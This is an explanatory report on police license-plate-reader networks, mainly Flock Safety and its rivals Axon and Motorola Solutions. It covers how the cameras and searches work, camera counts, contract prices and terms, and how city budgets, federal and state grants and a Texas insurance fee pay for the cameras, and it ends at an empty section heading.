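# Automated license-plate-reader networks sold to police: who funds them, who benefits, and the constitutional questions they raise

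## How a license-plate-reader network works

An automated license plate reader (ALPR) is a camera with software that photographs passing vehicles, converts each plate to text and stores the text with the time and place. American police have used the technology since the late 1990s, at first mainly to find stolen cars. Over the past decade, private companies have used it to build large networks. They put up roadside cameras for police departments, keep the records in online databases and let departments search one another's records across city and state lines. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, runs the biggest of these networks. It collects more than 20 billion plate scans a month, according to *Statement of Chad A. Marlow* (Marlow, 2026), Senate testimony for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against the cameras. That is about 57 scans a month for every person in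 the country.

### One car, one camera

A license-plate reader has to photograph the plates of moving cars day and night. According to *Automated License Plate Recognition*, a guide from the International Association of Chiefs of Police, the usual hardware is either a high-speed camera with an infrared filter or a pair of cameras, one infrared and one high-resolution. Infrared light makes the reflective plate stand out at night without a visible flash. SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026) notes that Flock's cameras are quick to install because they run on solar power and connect over the cellular network.

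Software then finds the plate in the picture and converts its characters to text using optical character recognition, the technique that turns a scanned page into an editable document. The software also estimates which state issued the plate and describes the vehicle's make, color, body type and what *How an Automatic License Plate Recognition System Works*, a guide on Flock's website (Lieberman, 2026), calls "distinguishing characteristics". These include dents, bumper stickers and roof racks. Flock markets the description as a Vehicle Signature. The description is useful when the plate is missing, temporary or swapped from another car, or when a witness remembers only a dark SUV.

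The system adds the time and the camera's location to create a read, which is a stored record of one vehicle passing one camera. A read contains no name, but it offers little anonymity because police can look up the plate's registered owner in state motor-vehicle records, and the owner is often the driver. Lieberman correctly stresses that Flock's plate data carries no names, birth dates or addresses, and Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) correctly adds that a picture of a rear plate cannot show who was driving.

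Software compares the text of each plate the camera reads with a hot list, which is a list of wanted plates. The list can include stolen cars, vehicles in AMBER Alerts for abducted children, cars linked to an active warrant, and plates that a department has added for its own cases. Some systems store the list in the reader's own memory, as the Minneapolis Police Department's *Automated License Plate Reader* policy describes. If the plates match, officers get an alert. According to an older Police Magazine article on a patrol-car system made by ELSAG, the officer's screen then shows the photograph, the software's reading of the plate and the reason the plate is on the list. The officer can catch a misread before stopping anyone by comparing the photograph with the reading.

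Even if there is no match, the system stores the read in the database. Flock's default retention period is 30 days, but the period varies from place to place. When the period ends, the read is deleted from the database, but any copies officers have saved remain. In Norfolk, Virginia, officers can download as much as they want during the 30 days, according to the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm that represents two local drivers in a suit against the city.

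The camera also stores files itself. In September 2026, hackers pulled down a Flock camera, copied its storage and gave the files to two news outlets, according to *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026). TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) reports a total of 1.6 million images and 27,321 video clips. Flock's legal white paper describes the output of its plate readers as still images, but this camera also recorded video. Files from one camera are not enough to establish how much of the video, if any, reaches the searchable database.

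### Live alerts and historical queries

Police use the network in two ways, and most of the later disputes depend on the difference. They receive an alert when a car they are already looking for passes a camera, and they run historical queries to search stored reads.

Flock's white paper illustrates alerts with a case from Taylorville, Illinois, where police added a missing elderly person's vehicle to the hot list. Cameras in neighboring towns detected it one after another, and the person got home safely. An alert requires only the hot list and the current read. If the plate doesn't match, the system has no further use for the read, so a network that only sent alerts could discard almost every read within seconds.

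For historical queries, the database has to keep everyone's plate reads, because nobody knows in advance which car will matter. Officers can run two quite different kinds of query on it.

In a narrower search, an officer starts with a known vehicle and retrieves its reads, which can be laid out on a map. Fortune (2026) reported that police used this method to trace a shooting suspect's car to a storage unit in New Hampshire less than a week after the shooting. The record is more complete when a driver passes more cameras. Norfolk installed 176 of them in 2023, and its police chief remarked that it would be hard to drive any distance without running into one. The suit there revealed that cameras had logged one of two Virginia drivers 526 times in about four months and the other 849 times, or roughly four and seven reads a day, according to SlashGear. Flock calls such observations sparse, and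 they do leave long gaps, since a read shows a car at an intersection but not where it went next. But people repeat their routes, so a few reads a day over several weeks can be enough to expose a commute or a weekly appointment.

The broader query starts with a place and a time, without a suspect, and returns the cars that were there. After a burglary, a detective might ask for every vehicle that passed the neighborhood entrance between two and three in the morning. Nearly all of them would be irrelevant. Marlow's testimony includes a less comfortable hypothetical, a request for the vehicles that drove to a senator's political event. The worry is fair, because that query differs from the burglary query only in its place and time.

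Detectives combine these steps in an investigation. For example, a detective pulls the list of cars near the scene, narrows it to gray SUVs, picks out one plate, and looks up where it has been over the past month. The detective then adds the plate to the hot list so that the next camera it passes sends an alert.

### Searching by description and by company

Officers can search by vehicle description, for example to narrow a list to gray SUVs. In the simplest kind of search, the officer picks from fields such as make and color, or types part of a plate. Flock also sells a feature called FreeForm, which accepts ordinary language, such as SlashGear's example, "red pickup truck with a dog in the bed".

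404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* documented at least hundreds of police searches for people, including "person on skateboard" and some that specified the target's race. According to Flock's white paper, nobody can search its plate-reader system for people. Both accounts may be true, because Flock also sells other products. Its Condor video cameras pan, tilt and zoom to follow people on foot, according to earlier 404 Media reporting cited in Schneier (2026), *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras*. 404 Media also attributes the ability to follow people to only some of Flock's cameras. The white paper's promise about plate readers therefore doesn't cover everything a department can search once it has bought the other products, and a city council reading the white paper could easily miss that.

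Police can also use plate reads alone to search for cars that travel together. The search collects the plates that passed the same cameras within a minute or two of a suspect's car and counts how often each one recurs. A single match is weak evidence, but two cars that pass the same five cameras in the same order are probably traveling together, though the drivers could be strangers with the same commute. The Institute for Justice argues that Norfolk's officers can use the records to work out whom drivers tend to meet, which would include people whose plates nobody had searched for.

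In modern systems, machine learning reads the plates, recognizes each vehicle's make, color and markings, and interprets FreeForm requests. People train these models by labeling examples, and 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* found that Flock had hired overseas freelancers to categorize images of vehicles and people in the United States. The systems use ordinary database operations to check plates against hot lists, look up a single plate, count cars travelling together and delete data.

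Marlow told the senators that the spread of the cameras has two causes, venture capital and artificial intelligence, and that without AI the tens of billions of monthly scans would be a haystack too big to search. The claim about searching seems right for descriptions and open-ended questions, but it overstates the need for AI when the plate is known. Once software has turned the plate into text, a plain index finds every read of it, however many scans there are. A rule that restricted only the AI features would not affect the most revealing search, one car's movements over a month.

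### Fixed cameras, patrol cars and repossession trucks

Most of the recent growth is in fixed readers, which are mounted on poles, traffic lights and overpasses and at the entrances to neighborhoods. Each one covers a single spot, but several along one road also show a car's direction and speed, according to *Automated License Plate Readers*, an explainer from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. Police can also mount a reader on a trailer and move it from week to week.

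Because readers on patrol cars move, they record the plates of parked cars as an officer drives down a residential street or through a parking lot. The database can then show where a car is parked overnight, which a camera on a highway ramp seldom captures.

Private vehicles collect reads too. beSpacific's *Automated License Plate Readers* reproduces a Congressional Research Service passage that lists "privately contracted vehicles" among the usual mounts for mobile readers. The best-known examples are the cars of repossession agents, who drive around looking for vehicles whose owners have stopped paying while their cameras record every other plate they pass. Digital Recognition Network, which Motorola Solutions acquired in 2019, gathers these reads into a commercial database. Flock pitched a plan to put devices in 350,000 ride-hailing and delivery vehicles, according to 404 Media reporting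 cited by SlashGear.

An ALPR records every car and does not issue tickets. People often confuse it with a speed camera, which measures how fast cars are going, photographs the ones over the limit and produces a ticket. Lieberman writes that Flock's plate cameras do not monitor speed or issue citations. Police can still use the pictures as evidence, and 404 Media reported that police ticketed a man after a Flock camera photographed him holding a phone at the wheel.

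Flock's plate readers do not include face recognition, which identifies a person from the geometry of the face. However, their photographs sometimes show the driver and passengers, and the Congressional Research Service cautions in *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use* (2026) that separate face-recognition software might be able to identify them.

### How many cameras, and whose

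Vendors do not publish camera locations, and cities keep adding and removing cameras, so every national count is an estimate. The best estimates come from two independent methods.

Volunteers log the cameras they find on the street. By September 27, 2026, they had mapped 142,848 active license-plate readers of all brands, 115,062 of them Flock's, according to DeFlock The USA's *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026), an analysis from a site that campaigns against the cameras. Such maps grow both when companies install new cameras and when volunteers log existing ones. They omit readers on patrol cars, which have no fixed location.

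The other count comes from Flock's own device records, which the security researcher Joshua Michael downloaded in December 2025. His map appeared to show a far bigger network than the "more than 120,000" cameras Flock had acknowledged. *Flock Wants the Most Detailed Map of Its Surveillance Cameras Taken Offline* (Mazurov, 2026), written for The Intercept, put the figure at over 170,000. The Intercept's staff checked six locations in Arizona and found a camera at each, but six visits are too few to show how many of the mapped cameras exist. DeFlock The USA found that the file's 183,858 plate-camera entries included 41,281 that Flock was still planning and 18,939 it had retired, which leaves 123,638 in service, close to the company's public figure. DeFlock's correction is more believable because the group wants the cameras gone and had reason to prefer the larger number.

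Flock's 123,638 cameras and the 27,786 of other brands on the volunteers' map add up to about 151,000 fixed readers nationwide. This total is rough because the two counts date from nine months apart and the count for other brands is probably too low. *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network* (Figueroa, 2026) reports that Flock has cameras in every state except Hawaii. Flock's 20 billion scans a month work out to roughly 5,500 vehicles a day per camera.

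In a 2020 federal survey cited by the Congressional Research Service, every police department serving more than a million residents used plate readers, compared with about 22% of departments overall. Current use is harder to estimate because the survey predates much of Flock's expansion. SlashGear puts the number of Flock's law-enforcement customers at more than 5,000.

Flock's main rivals are larger companies for which plate readers are one product among several. Motorola Solutions, best known for police radios, sells readers under the Vigilant name and owns the repossession-truck database. Axon, which makes the Taser and most American police body cameras, is combining plate readers with its body cameras, drones and AI software on a single platform. DeFlock The USA's *One Company, Every Camera* (2026) criticizes this trend. Verkada sells security cameras to businesses and schools as well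 as to public agencies. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of Flock in August 2026. The following month he extended it to all three rivals, as his office announced in *Hawley Expands Investigation into Surveillance Cameras, Warns Flock Competitors* (2026).

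## What the companies sell and how they earn money

Flock owns the cameras it installs for police departments. A department pays an annual fee for each camera, and in return Flock maintains the hardware and stores the license-plate reads. Officers can search those reads, along with reads from other customers that have agreed to share theirs. If the department stops paying, Flock removes the cameras and officers lose access to the database.

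A Flock subscription costs about as much in the fifth year as in the first, and the city keeps paying for as long as it uses the cameras. By contrast, a department that buys a patrol car pays most of the cost at the start and can drive the car for as long as it runs. The subscription suits police chiefs too, because they don't have to get a large purchase through a single year's budget and Flock repairs faults at its own expense.

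### Prices and terms

The Bloomington Commission on Sustainability and Resilience's *Meeting Packet Addendum* (2026) gives an unusually full view of the business because it includes the Indiana city's Flock contracts, invoices and some emails. The police ordered ten cameras in December 2023 at $3,000 each per year, plus $650 each for installation, for a two-year total of $66,500. The order form also shows a $90,000 discount, which is more than that total, so few cities probably pay Flock's list price.

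Other cities' documents show similar prices. Flock Safety's *Budgetary Quote* (2025) for Flagstaff, Arizona, comes to $112,000 a year for 36 devices, or about $3,100 each. Axon charges about the same in Denver, where the council voted 7–6 to pay $150,000 for 50 cameras for one year, according to CBS News' *Denver City Council approves contract*. Flock charged less in August 2021, when its order form for Palm Bay, Florida, listed cameras at $2,500 each, with free installation and the price fixed for five years (Flock Safety, 2021).

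Bloomington's contract renews automatically for two more years unless either side gives notice at least 30 days before the term ends. The master agreement that came with a later Bloomington order allows Flock to raise its fees only at renewal, with 60 days' notice. A city that learns of an increase on the last permitted day therefore has about a month, perhaps two council meetings, to decide whether to leave. If it does nothing, it pays the higher price for the whole next term.

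Leaving before the term ends is harder. Bloomington can end the agreement if Flock breaches it and fails to fix the problem within 30 days, or if the council doesn't appropriate the money. Leaving for lack of funding carries no penalty, and the option is useful because councils vote on a budget every year. But a council that kept funding plate readers and only wanted a different supplier might have trouble using it.

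Some orders are stricter. The City of Everett's *Flock Safety Order Form A-1.A* (2025) commits the Washington city to paying $500,000 over two years for a package that includes radar. Everett pays $50,000 at signing and the other $450,000 after the first year. After an opt-out period, the city generally cannot terminate the order and owes the invoices for the rest of the term.

Suppose a city takes 100 cameras for five years at Bloomington's price. The subscription would cost $1.5 million (100 × $3,000 × 5) and installation $65,000, for a total of $1,565,000. Bloomington's price holds for only two years, though, so the city would renew twice during the five years, and a 10% rise at each renewal would add $123,000. The location of the cameras can add more than that. Under its contract with the City of Santa Ana (2025), Flock charges $5,000 to install a camera where a site requires a special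 transportation-department pole, a charge that applies in California and four other states.

| Terms for 100 cameras over five years | Subscription | Installation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palm Bay, 2021 | $1,250,000 | $0 | $1,250,000 |
| Bloomington, 2023 | $1,500,000 | $65,000 | $1,565,000 |
| Bloomington, with a 10% rise at each renewal | $1,623,000 | $65,000 | $1,688,000 |
| Bloomington, with a special pole at every site | $1,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,000,000 |

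The last row is an extreme case, since few cities would need a special pole everywhere.

### Who owns the cameras and the data

Flock owns the cameras, but the city bears the risk of theft and damage. It can pay to replace a stolen or smashed camera, which costs $800 in Santa Ana, or go without. Bloomington's agreement gives the city no refund if it doesn't replace the camera. This expense is no longer remote. Vandals had attacked Flock cameras in at least 36 states by August 2026, according to NPR reporting that Gioino cites in *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (2026).

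The city owns the data, and Flock promises not to sell it. However, Flock has a perpetual right to use anonymized data, from which it has permanently removed anything that could identify a person, to improve its products and train machine-learning models. In March 2026 a Berkeley police oversight board objected that this right outlasts the contract, and pointed out that the city could not object if the contract passed to a new owner of the company (City of Berkeley, 2026). Bloomington agreed to the same two terms. Flock probably loses little by anonymizing the data, because a photograph with the plate blurred is still useful for training software to recognize a gray SUV.

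Gioino reports a more alarming term from an audit of the Los Angeles Police Department's contracts. It lets Flock use "the foregoing" for any purpose in its sole discretion, and Gioino takes that phrase to cover the city's data. Bloomington's agreement contains nearly the same sentence, but there "the foregoing" means Flock's own software and intellectual property, which by definition excludes footage. If the Los Angeles contract follows the same template, this is an ordinary software clause and Gioino misreads it. The Los Angeles police have drafted explicit language that bars any vendor from using city data to train or improve AI.

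### Why each new customer helps the others

The price per camera only roughly reflects the value of the service, because most of the data officers can search comes from cameras that other customers pay for. Flock's quote to Flagstaff covered 36 devices, while the company has roughly 124,000 plate cameras in service nationwide. The quote also included plate lookups across Flock's state and national networks, on every camera whose owner had opted in. Flock advertised this as 10 billion additional reads a month.

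Economists call this a network effect because the product becomes more useful to each customer as others join. If two neighboring towns with ten cameras each share access, detectives in both can search 20 cameras at no extra cost. A third town that joins with ten cameras pays for ten but can search 30, and the first two towns can then search all 30 without paying more. Private customers also add cameras to the pool. Flock told Bloomington in 2024 that purchases by homeowners' associations and businesses meant "an ever-increasing amount of cameras and data at no additional cost".

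Most car trips are short, so a camera in the next town is worth far more to a detective than one a thousand miles away. Distant cameras also come with fewer features. Under Bloomington's order, officers can look up a plate across the state and national networks, but they can search another department's cameras by vehicle description only if that department shares directly with them.

Each department that restricts outside searches of its data makes the subscription slightly less valuable to Flock's other customers, so Flock has a commercial reason to make sharing easy and restrictions rare. That interest conflicts with the aims of a city council that wants tight limits on access.

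### How hard it is to leave

Several cities have switched from Flock to Axon, even though a strong network effect should make Flock hard to leave because a departing city loses access to other Flock customers' cameras. Denver switched with fewer than half as many cameras as Flock had operated there. In October 2026, Reno's council voted 5–2 for an eight-year, $21.8 million Axon agreement that includes replacements for its Flock cameras (Heath, 2026, *Flock is out in Reno*). On December 3, Fresno's council unanimously approved a $26.6 million Axon agreement with 88 plate readers (Morano, 2026, *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*). Post Independent's *Glenwood Springs approves Axon public safety technology contract* describes the same switch in a small Colorado city.

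The subscription model partly explains why cities could leave Flock. They never owned the cameras, so they lose no investment when Flock removes them, and with a 30-day retention period they lose only a month of plate reads. Paying another company to install 100 cameras would cost $65,000 at Bloomington's rate. The main loss is access to Flock's network, which matters more when more neighboring departments stay with Flock.

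These cities still kept plate readers. Fresno residents had campaigned against Flock for almost a year and objected just as strongly to Axon's products. Council member Mike Karbassi answered that police had long used plate readers to solve violent crimes and that taking them away was too great a risk. The council appears to care more about keeping the technology than about which company supplies it, but it did require a vote on rules for the cameras before anyone turns them on.

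Axon may be harder to leave than Flock. It sells plate readers as part of a bundle, with many products under a single long contract, and it was already a major supplier in Reno and Fresno. In a 2022 memo, City of Reno staff recommended a ten-year Axon contract partly because it would lock in equipment prices. Fresno followed in July 2024 with an $18.4 million bundle of body cameras, Tasers, and police records and dispatch software, according to the City of Fresno's *Legislation / ID 24-914*. Council member Miguel Arias complained about how much of the department depended on one company and about a clause that allowed renewal without a council vote, according to Fresnoland's *Fresno City Council approves eminent domain actions* (2024).

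Police departments can replace plate readers more easily than body cameras or dispatch software. They often have to keep body-camera video for years as evidence, so a department that changes supplier must either move a large archive or keep paying for it. If a city replaces its dispatch software, officers have to learn a new system.

Bundling also obscures what the readers cost. At $3,000 each per year, Fresno's 88 readers would cost about $1.3 million over five years, or 5% of the $26.6 million contract. A later council that wanted to remove only the readers would save little and would have to reopen a contract that also covers emergency-call software.

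Cities can still decline part of a bundle before they sign. In September 2026 Covington, Kentucky, approved a ten-year Axon contract that included body cameras, Tasers and a drone but left out the plate readers, according to WVXU's *Covington will get AI, tasers and a drone from Axon* (2026). The city has used another company's readers since 2010. A critic told the commissioners that Covington would still lose its negotiating power by committing to one vendor for ten years. That seems right, but Reno's staff also had a point, since a long contract with fixed prices protects a city from the increases that Flock can impose every two years.

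### Flock, Axon and Motorola Solutions

Flock relies on venture capital as well as subscriptions. Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley investment firm, led its funding rounds in 2021 and 2025, and Tiger Global led one in 2022 that valued the company at $3.5 billion. In March 2025, Flock announced another $275 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion, with Founders Fund, Kleiner Perkins, Greenoaks and Y Combinator among the other backers (Flock Safety, 2025). Gioino reports that Flock disclosed a further $500 million in April 2026, at a valuation of $8.3 billion, and has raised $1.2 billion in total.

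Flock's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, passed $500 million in the first half of 2026, up from just over $300 million when it announced the March 2025 round. Revenue grew by about two thirds between the two rounds, while the valuation rose by only 11%. Investors valued Flock at about 25 times recurring revenue in 2025 and about 17 times in 2026. The public backlash may explain some of the drop, but this ratio usually falls as fast-growing companies get bigger. Chief executive Garrett Langley says Flock is adding customers ten times as fast as it loses them.

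At $3,000 a year each, Flock's 124,000 or so plate cameras would bring in about $370 million annually, roughly three quarters of its recurring revenue. This estimate is rough because customers pay different prices and the camera count dates from December 2025, but it is consistent with Flock's confirmation to Gioino that more than half of its new revenue now comes from other products. Flock grew by selling plate readers, and investors who paid $8.3 billion are counting on it to sell police many other products as well.

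Axon is publicly traded and much larger than Flock. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $908.6 million, up 28% from a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Axon Enterprise Q3 2026* (2026). It expects about $3.6 billion for the full year. Recurring revenue from software and services alone is about $1.75 billion, more than three times Flock's. Axon's market value was $48.9 billion on August 5, according to StockStory's *Axon (NASDAQ:AXON) Reports Bullish Q2 CY2026* (2026). Plate readers are a small part of its business, so Axon could afford to sell them cheaply to win or keep a larger contract. Flock can do the same only to the extent that its newer products succeed.

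Motorola Solutions, also publicly traded, reported sales of about $10.8 billion for 2024, mostly from radios and other equipment unrelated to license plates. Besides its Vigilant readers, it has the database of plate reads collected by repossession trucks. Because those reads don't depend on police departments buying cameras, Motorola can offer wide coverage even where it has few government customers.

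### Drones, video and AI search

Bloomington's payments to Flock show how a small order can grow. By March 2026 the city had paid about $237,000, of which only about $77,000 was for plate readers and their installation. Most of the rest went on mobile security trailers, which carry video cameras, a flashing blue light and a loudspeaker. Each of the first two cost $25,000 a year, as much as eight plate readers, and the city later added two more at $20,000. It also bought four Condor video cameras.

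Software upgrades can be even more profitable because the cameras are already in place. Flock charges extra for a package that finds vehicles traveling together and lets police search for a car using a photograph. Once Flock has written the software, selling it to another department costs little.

Drones are the most expensive add-on. Police send them to emergency calls ahead of officers. Fresno planned to pay Axon $234,471 for two, with software and support, according to the City of Fresno's *Legislation / ID 25-1677*. dpa-AFX's *Axon Swings To Profit In Q3; Invests $1.2 Bln In Skydio* (2026) reports that Axon invested $1.2 billion in the drone maker Skydio in November 2026. That is as much as Flock has raised in total.

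Companies now often sell drones and plate readers together. San Angelo, Texas, agreed in November to pay Axon $8.8 million over eight years for body cameras, drones and plate readers, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Council Approves $8.8M Axon Public Safety Technology Contract* (2026). In August, Hayward, California, considered a five-year package that included drones and 64 replacement readers for up to $2.9 million (City of Hayward, 2026). Sacramento's $17.7 million renewal with Axon differed slightly and included AI video tools and equipment for detecting other people's drones, according to Wu's *Sacramento's $17.7M Axon contract buys body cameras, AI video tools* (2026).

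### How the companies win orders

Cities normally ask for competing bids on large purchases, but they can skip this step when only one company can supply what they need. Flock helps them make that case. In November 2024 Langley sent Bloomington a letter stating that no other vendor offered Flock's combination of hardware, software and national network. Any company could truthfully say the same of its own product, so the claim does not establish whether a rival's product would have met the city's needs.

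Bloomington used the letter to buy its first two trailers without bids. Staff also justified the purchase by saying that another vendor's trailers would be incompatible with the Flock software the police already had. Fresno police chose Flock in 2024 as "uniquely qualified," and Landon (2024), in *Legislation / ID 24-204*, asked the council to approve a three-year subscription of about $1.5 million. Oakland police asked their council to waive competitive bidding for a two-year Flock contract of up to $2.25 million, according to the department's *OPD Community Safety Camera System, And FLOCK Safety Contract*.

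Flock based its claim to be unique partly on exclusive partnerships, but later events weakened that claim. The material accompanying Langley's letter described Flock as the only plate-reader company officially partnered with Axon and with Prepared911, which makes software for emergency calls. Two years later, Axon was replacing Flock's cameras with its own, and Prepared911 was included in Axon's Fresno bundle.

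Axon avoids bidding in other ways. Ann Arbor, Michigan, bought a five-year, $2.97 million package in July 2026 through Sourcewell, a purchasing cooperative whose ready-made contracts let member governments skip their own bidding, according to the City of Ann Arbor's *Resolution to Approve a Master Services and Purchasing Agreement with Axon Enterprise* (2026). Fresno bought its 2024 bundle without competing bids and with discounts of several million dollars because its police had agreed to be a "development partner" for Axon's software. As in Everett, the council approved a contract whose largest bills come later, with yearly payments rising to more than $5.5 million by the fourth year.

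In local politics, selling plate readers overlaps with lobbying, because the council that votes on the contract also writes the rules for the readers. The company's best advocate is often its customer, the police department, because a chief who says officers need a tool carries more weight with a council than a salesperson would. Fresno's police chief, Mindy Casto, argued for the Axon agreement throughout a two-and-a-half-hour debate.

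Langley has tried to enlist police more openly. In a December 2025 email to the Bloomington department, he described Flock and its police customers as "under coordinated attack" by activists who wanted to "normalize lawlessness", accused them of turning public-records requests into a weapon, and said he hoped the police would join the fight. City council member Isabel Piedmont-Smith cited this attack on critics in a letter urging the mayor to cancel the contracts. Langley had also assured the police that Flock had never been hacked. In her letter, she also cited a researcher who had shown, three weeks before the email, that anyone with physical access could break into a Flock camera in under 30 seconds.

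## Who pays for the cameras

The Texas Department of Public Safety, the state police force, runs hundreds of Flock cameras along highways and near the state's borders. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that drivers pay for many of them through a fee on their car insurance. Flock owns the cameras. In June 2026, officers from 3,075 agencies searched the network, including 2,679 agencies outside Texas, according to a later Tribune count.

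Paying for a camera, owning it and searching its plate reads are separate roles. The department that ordered a camera generally controls its reads, even if another government paid for it, and most of the agencies that search those reads pay nothing toward the camera. A resident who objects to out-of-state searches therefore needs the department to change its sharing settings. The city council doesn't always pay for the camera, so a resident who objects to the camera itself has to find out who does.

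### City and county budgets

In the simplest arrangement, the city or county pays the subscription from its general fund, the pool of local taxes that also covers parks and libraries. Dallas pays for about 300 Flock cameras from its own budget. In September 2026, council member Adam Bazaldua proposed cutting $1.5 million from the city's Flock funding (Cardona, 2026, *Dallas could eliminate $1.5M in Flock camera funding*). Only three council members voted to cancel the contract itself (Brown, *DPD and Flock agree to keep state-funding cameras active*).

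Michael Soyfer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, says in *Inside Virginia’s city halls, concerns, confusion rise with Flock surveillance protests* (Falayi, 2026) that in many places police sign the contract without a council vote. His firm is suing Norfolk over its cameras, and his remark is an impression rather than a count. But it is plausible, because cities commonly let officials sign smaller contracts on their own. At about $3,000 per camera a year, a first order of ten may be small enough to qualify.

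Cameras may stay on even after a city council votes against them. Denver's council unanimously rejected a $666,000 extension of the city's Flock contract in May 2025. The mayor's office kept the cameras running while a task force reviewed them, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF).

### Federal grants

Two federal programs pay for many kinds of police equipment, including plate readers. The Justice Department runs the Byrne Justice Assistance Grants, and the Department of Homeland Security runs a grant program meant mainly for counterterrorism. Police can use readers bought with either grant for everyday work.

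The city council in Jackson, Michigan, approved a federal grant of $40,174 for local police agencies, Kukulka reported in *Mich. county’s LE agencies awarded $40K for license plate readers, other equipment*. The city police planned to use their share to maintain readers in use since 2022. In California, Santa Cruz police sought a homeland-security grant for Flock cameras at every entrance to and exit from the city, with local money paying for more, according to EFF.

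EFF argues that the federal government gets data in return for such grants. Homeland-security money also supports fusion centers, regional offices where federal, state and local agencies pool information. EFF cites a report by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, that immigration agents used a Philadelphia-area center to search the city's license-plate data. That case shows that federal agents can reach local data through a fusion center, but not that a camera grant obliges a city to let them.

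Congress sent cities one-time pandemic relief under the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021, and councils could put some of it toward policing. *All the Ways to Fund LPR Technology Without a Grant* (Ballard, 2026), a Flock guide by a retired Tennessee police officer, still lists it as an option. But cities generally had to commit the money by the end of 2024 and must spend it by the end of 2026, so it can hardly pay for a new program now. Any city still using it for plate readers will soon need another source.

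It is unclear how much federal money goes to plate readers. A spokesman for Texas governor Greg Abbott told The Texas Tribune that most outside funding for cities' Flock cameras was federal, but gave no figures. The spokesman also had a motive to say this, because Abbott appoints most of the board that awards the state's grants. Records have long been poor. In 2012 the ACLU and 38 of its affiliates requested documents on plate readers from agencies across the country, and the ACLU's *State secrecy and opaque funding programs cloud public's understanding of federal grants* describes the obstacles they met.

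### State grants

In one of the largest awards, California's Board of State and Community Corrections (BSCC) gave $242.25 million in September 2023 to 38 police departments and sheriff's offices to fight organized retail theft, vehicle theft and cargo theft. BSCC's *ORT Prevention Dashboard* lists grants from about $400,000 for Campbell to $23.7 million for Fresno and its partner agencies. Most of the departments planned to buy plate readers, according to NBC Bay Area. Citrus Heights, a Sacramento suburb, received $2.75 million for 98 Flock plate readers and 11 of the company's Condor video cameras, Hazlip reported in *Citrus Heights police awarded $2.7M grant for cameras to combat retail theft*.

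Councils voted on these grants. In Fresno, the council approved the police department's initial plans, which included 75 Flock readers and 25 more officers, according to Fresnoland (2023). In 2026, the unspent grant money went back to the council, where carrying over $116,500 required five votes and was subject to the mayor's veto, according to the City of Fresno's *Adopting the 9th Amendment to the Annual Appropriation Resolution* (2026).

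In its *Transmittal of the Grant Application and Award* (2023), the Los Angeles Police Commission asked the mayor and council to approve 13 actions together. One would accept the $15.65 million grant. Another would let the police chief negotiate a contract of up to $7.57 million, almost half the grant, for more plate readers. The commission didn't name a vendor in its request, although the accompanying report mentioned Motorola and Flock as possibilities. The council could therefore accept the grant and cap the contract's cost in a single vote, but it had no vendor's contract terms to review.

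In Texas, the money came less directly, through a fee on car insurance. In 2023 the legislature unanimously added $1 to the annual fee to combat the theft of catalytic converters, exhaust parts that contain precious metals. The law did not mention plate readers, but when a small state agency, the Motor Vehicle Crime Prevention Authority, asked police how to spend the money, plate readers were by far their top choice. The agency then put at least $30 million into more than 3,200 Flock cameras, about a quarter of all those in Texas. The law's author, Senator Carol Alvarado, told The Texas Tribune that she hadn't had this use in mind and was surprised to learn of it.

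The grants to local police ranged from $7,000 for two cameras in Bellmead to almost $1.7 million for 201 in Dallas. Cibolo, a city of 36,000 near San Antonio, went from 11 cameras to 52. The grants covered the entire network in El Paso and Laredo. The agency doesn't publish how much of its money goes to Flock, so reporters worked it out from the agendas and documents of 101 city councils and county commissions. The true total is probably higher, because another 124 grants have no clear public record of what police bought.

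### When a grant ends

Plate-reader subscriptions can continue indefinitely, but the grants that help pay for them last a few years at most. Sumner, Washington, used a $50,000 grant to pay for the first year of its Flock system, including installation, and then owed roughly $39,000 a year. The grant would cover about a quarter of the cost over five years. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Organized Retail Crime Grant Program*, the state will pay for only one year of a multi-year contract.

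California's departments will soon face the same bill. Under the Los Angeles agreement, the state will not reimburse program spending after December 31, 2026, except for a final audit and evaluation. At $3,000 per reader per year, Citrus Heights' 98 plate readers would cost the city $294,000 annually.

On August 27, 2026, as The Texas Tribune prepared to publish its findings, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered state agencies without warning to pause spending on Flock cameras. Departments that had counted on more than $10.9 million in grants for Flock cameras and software in 2027 had to decide whether to cover the cost themselves. By September 24, at least 900 cameras were off and 14 cities and counties had dropped their contracts (Runnels, 2026, *At least 900 Flock cameras have been unplugged in Texas*).

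| City | Cameras that relied on state grants | Yearly cost at $3,000 each | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 321 | $963,000 | Planned to cancel, then kept them when Flock paused payments |
| Laredo | 165 | $495,000 | Planned a referendum for May 2027 |
| El Paso | 150 | $450,000 | Decided to stop using them |
| Killeen | 76 | $228,000 | Waited for guidance from the state |

Dallas is the most informative case because it had two sets of the same cameras with different funding. The council kept the roughly 300 that the city paid for, while police at first planned to cancel the 321 that relied on state grants. Washington Examiner's *Dallas shuts down hundreds of Flock cameras after Abbott pauses funding* (2026) quotes police as saying they were complying with the governor's order. But Abbott had let cities decide whether to take cameras down, and Dallas could have offered to pay for all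 of them. The department apparently valued the grant-funded cameras less than the others, at least at full price. Politics makes it hard to be sure, since Flock was unpopular and an election was two months away.

The state has since tightened its position. In October the state comptroller, Don Huffines, barred the use of state grant money for Flock cameras and other plate readers (Rains, 2026, *Texas bans use of state grant money for Flock cameras*). In November lawmakers proposed writing a ban on the agency's grants for Flock cameras into law (Runnels, 2026, *Lawmakers propose banning Flock camera grants by Texas agency*).

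### Free trials and grace periods

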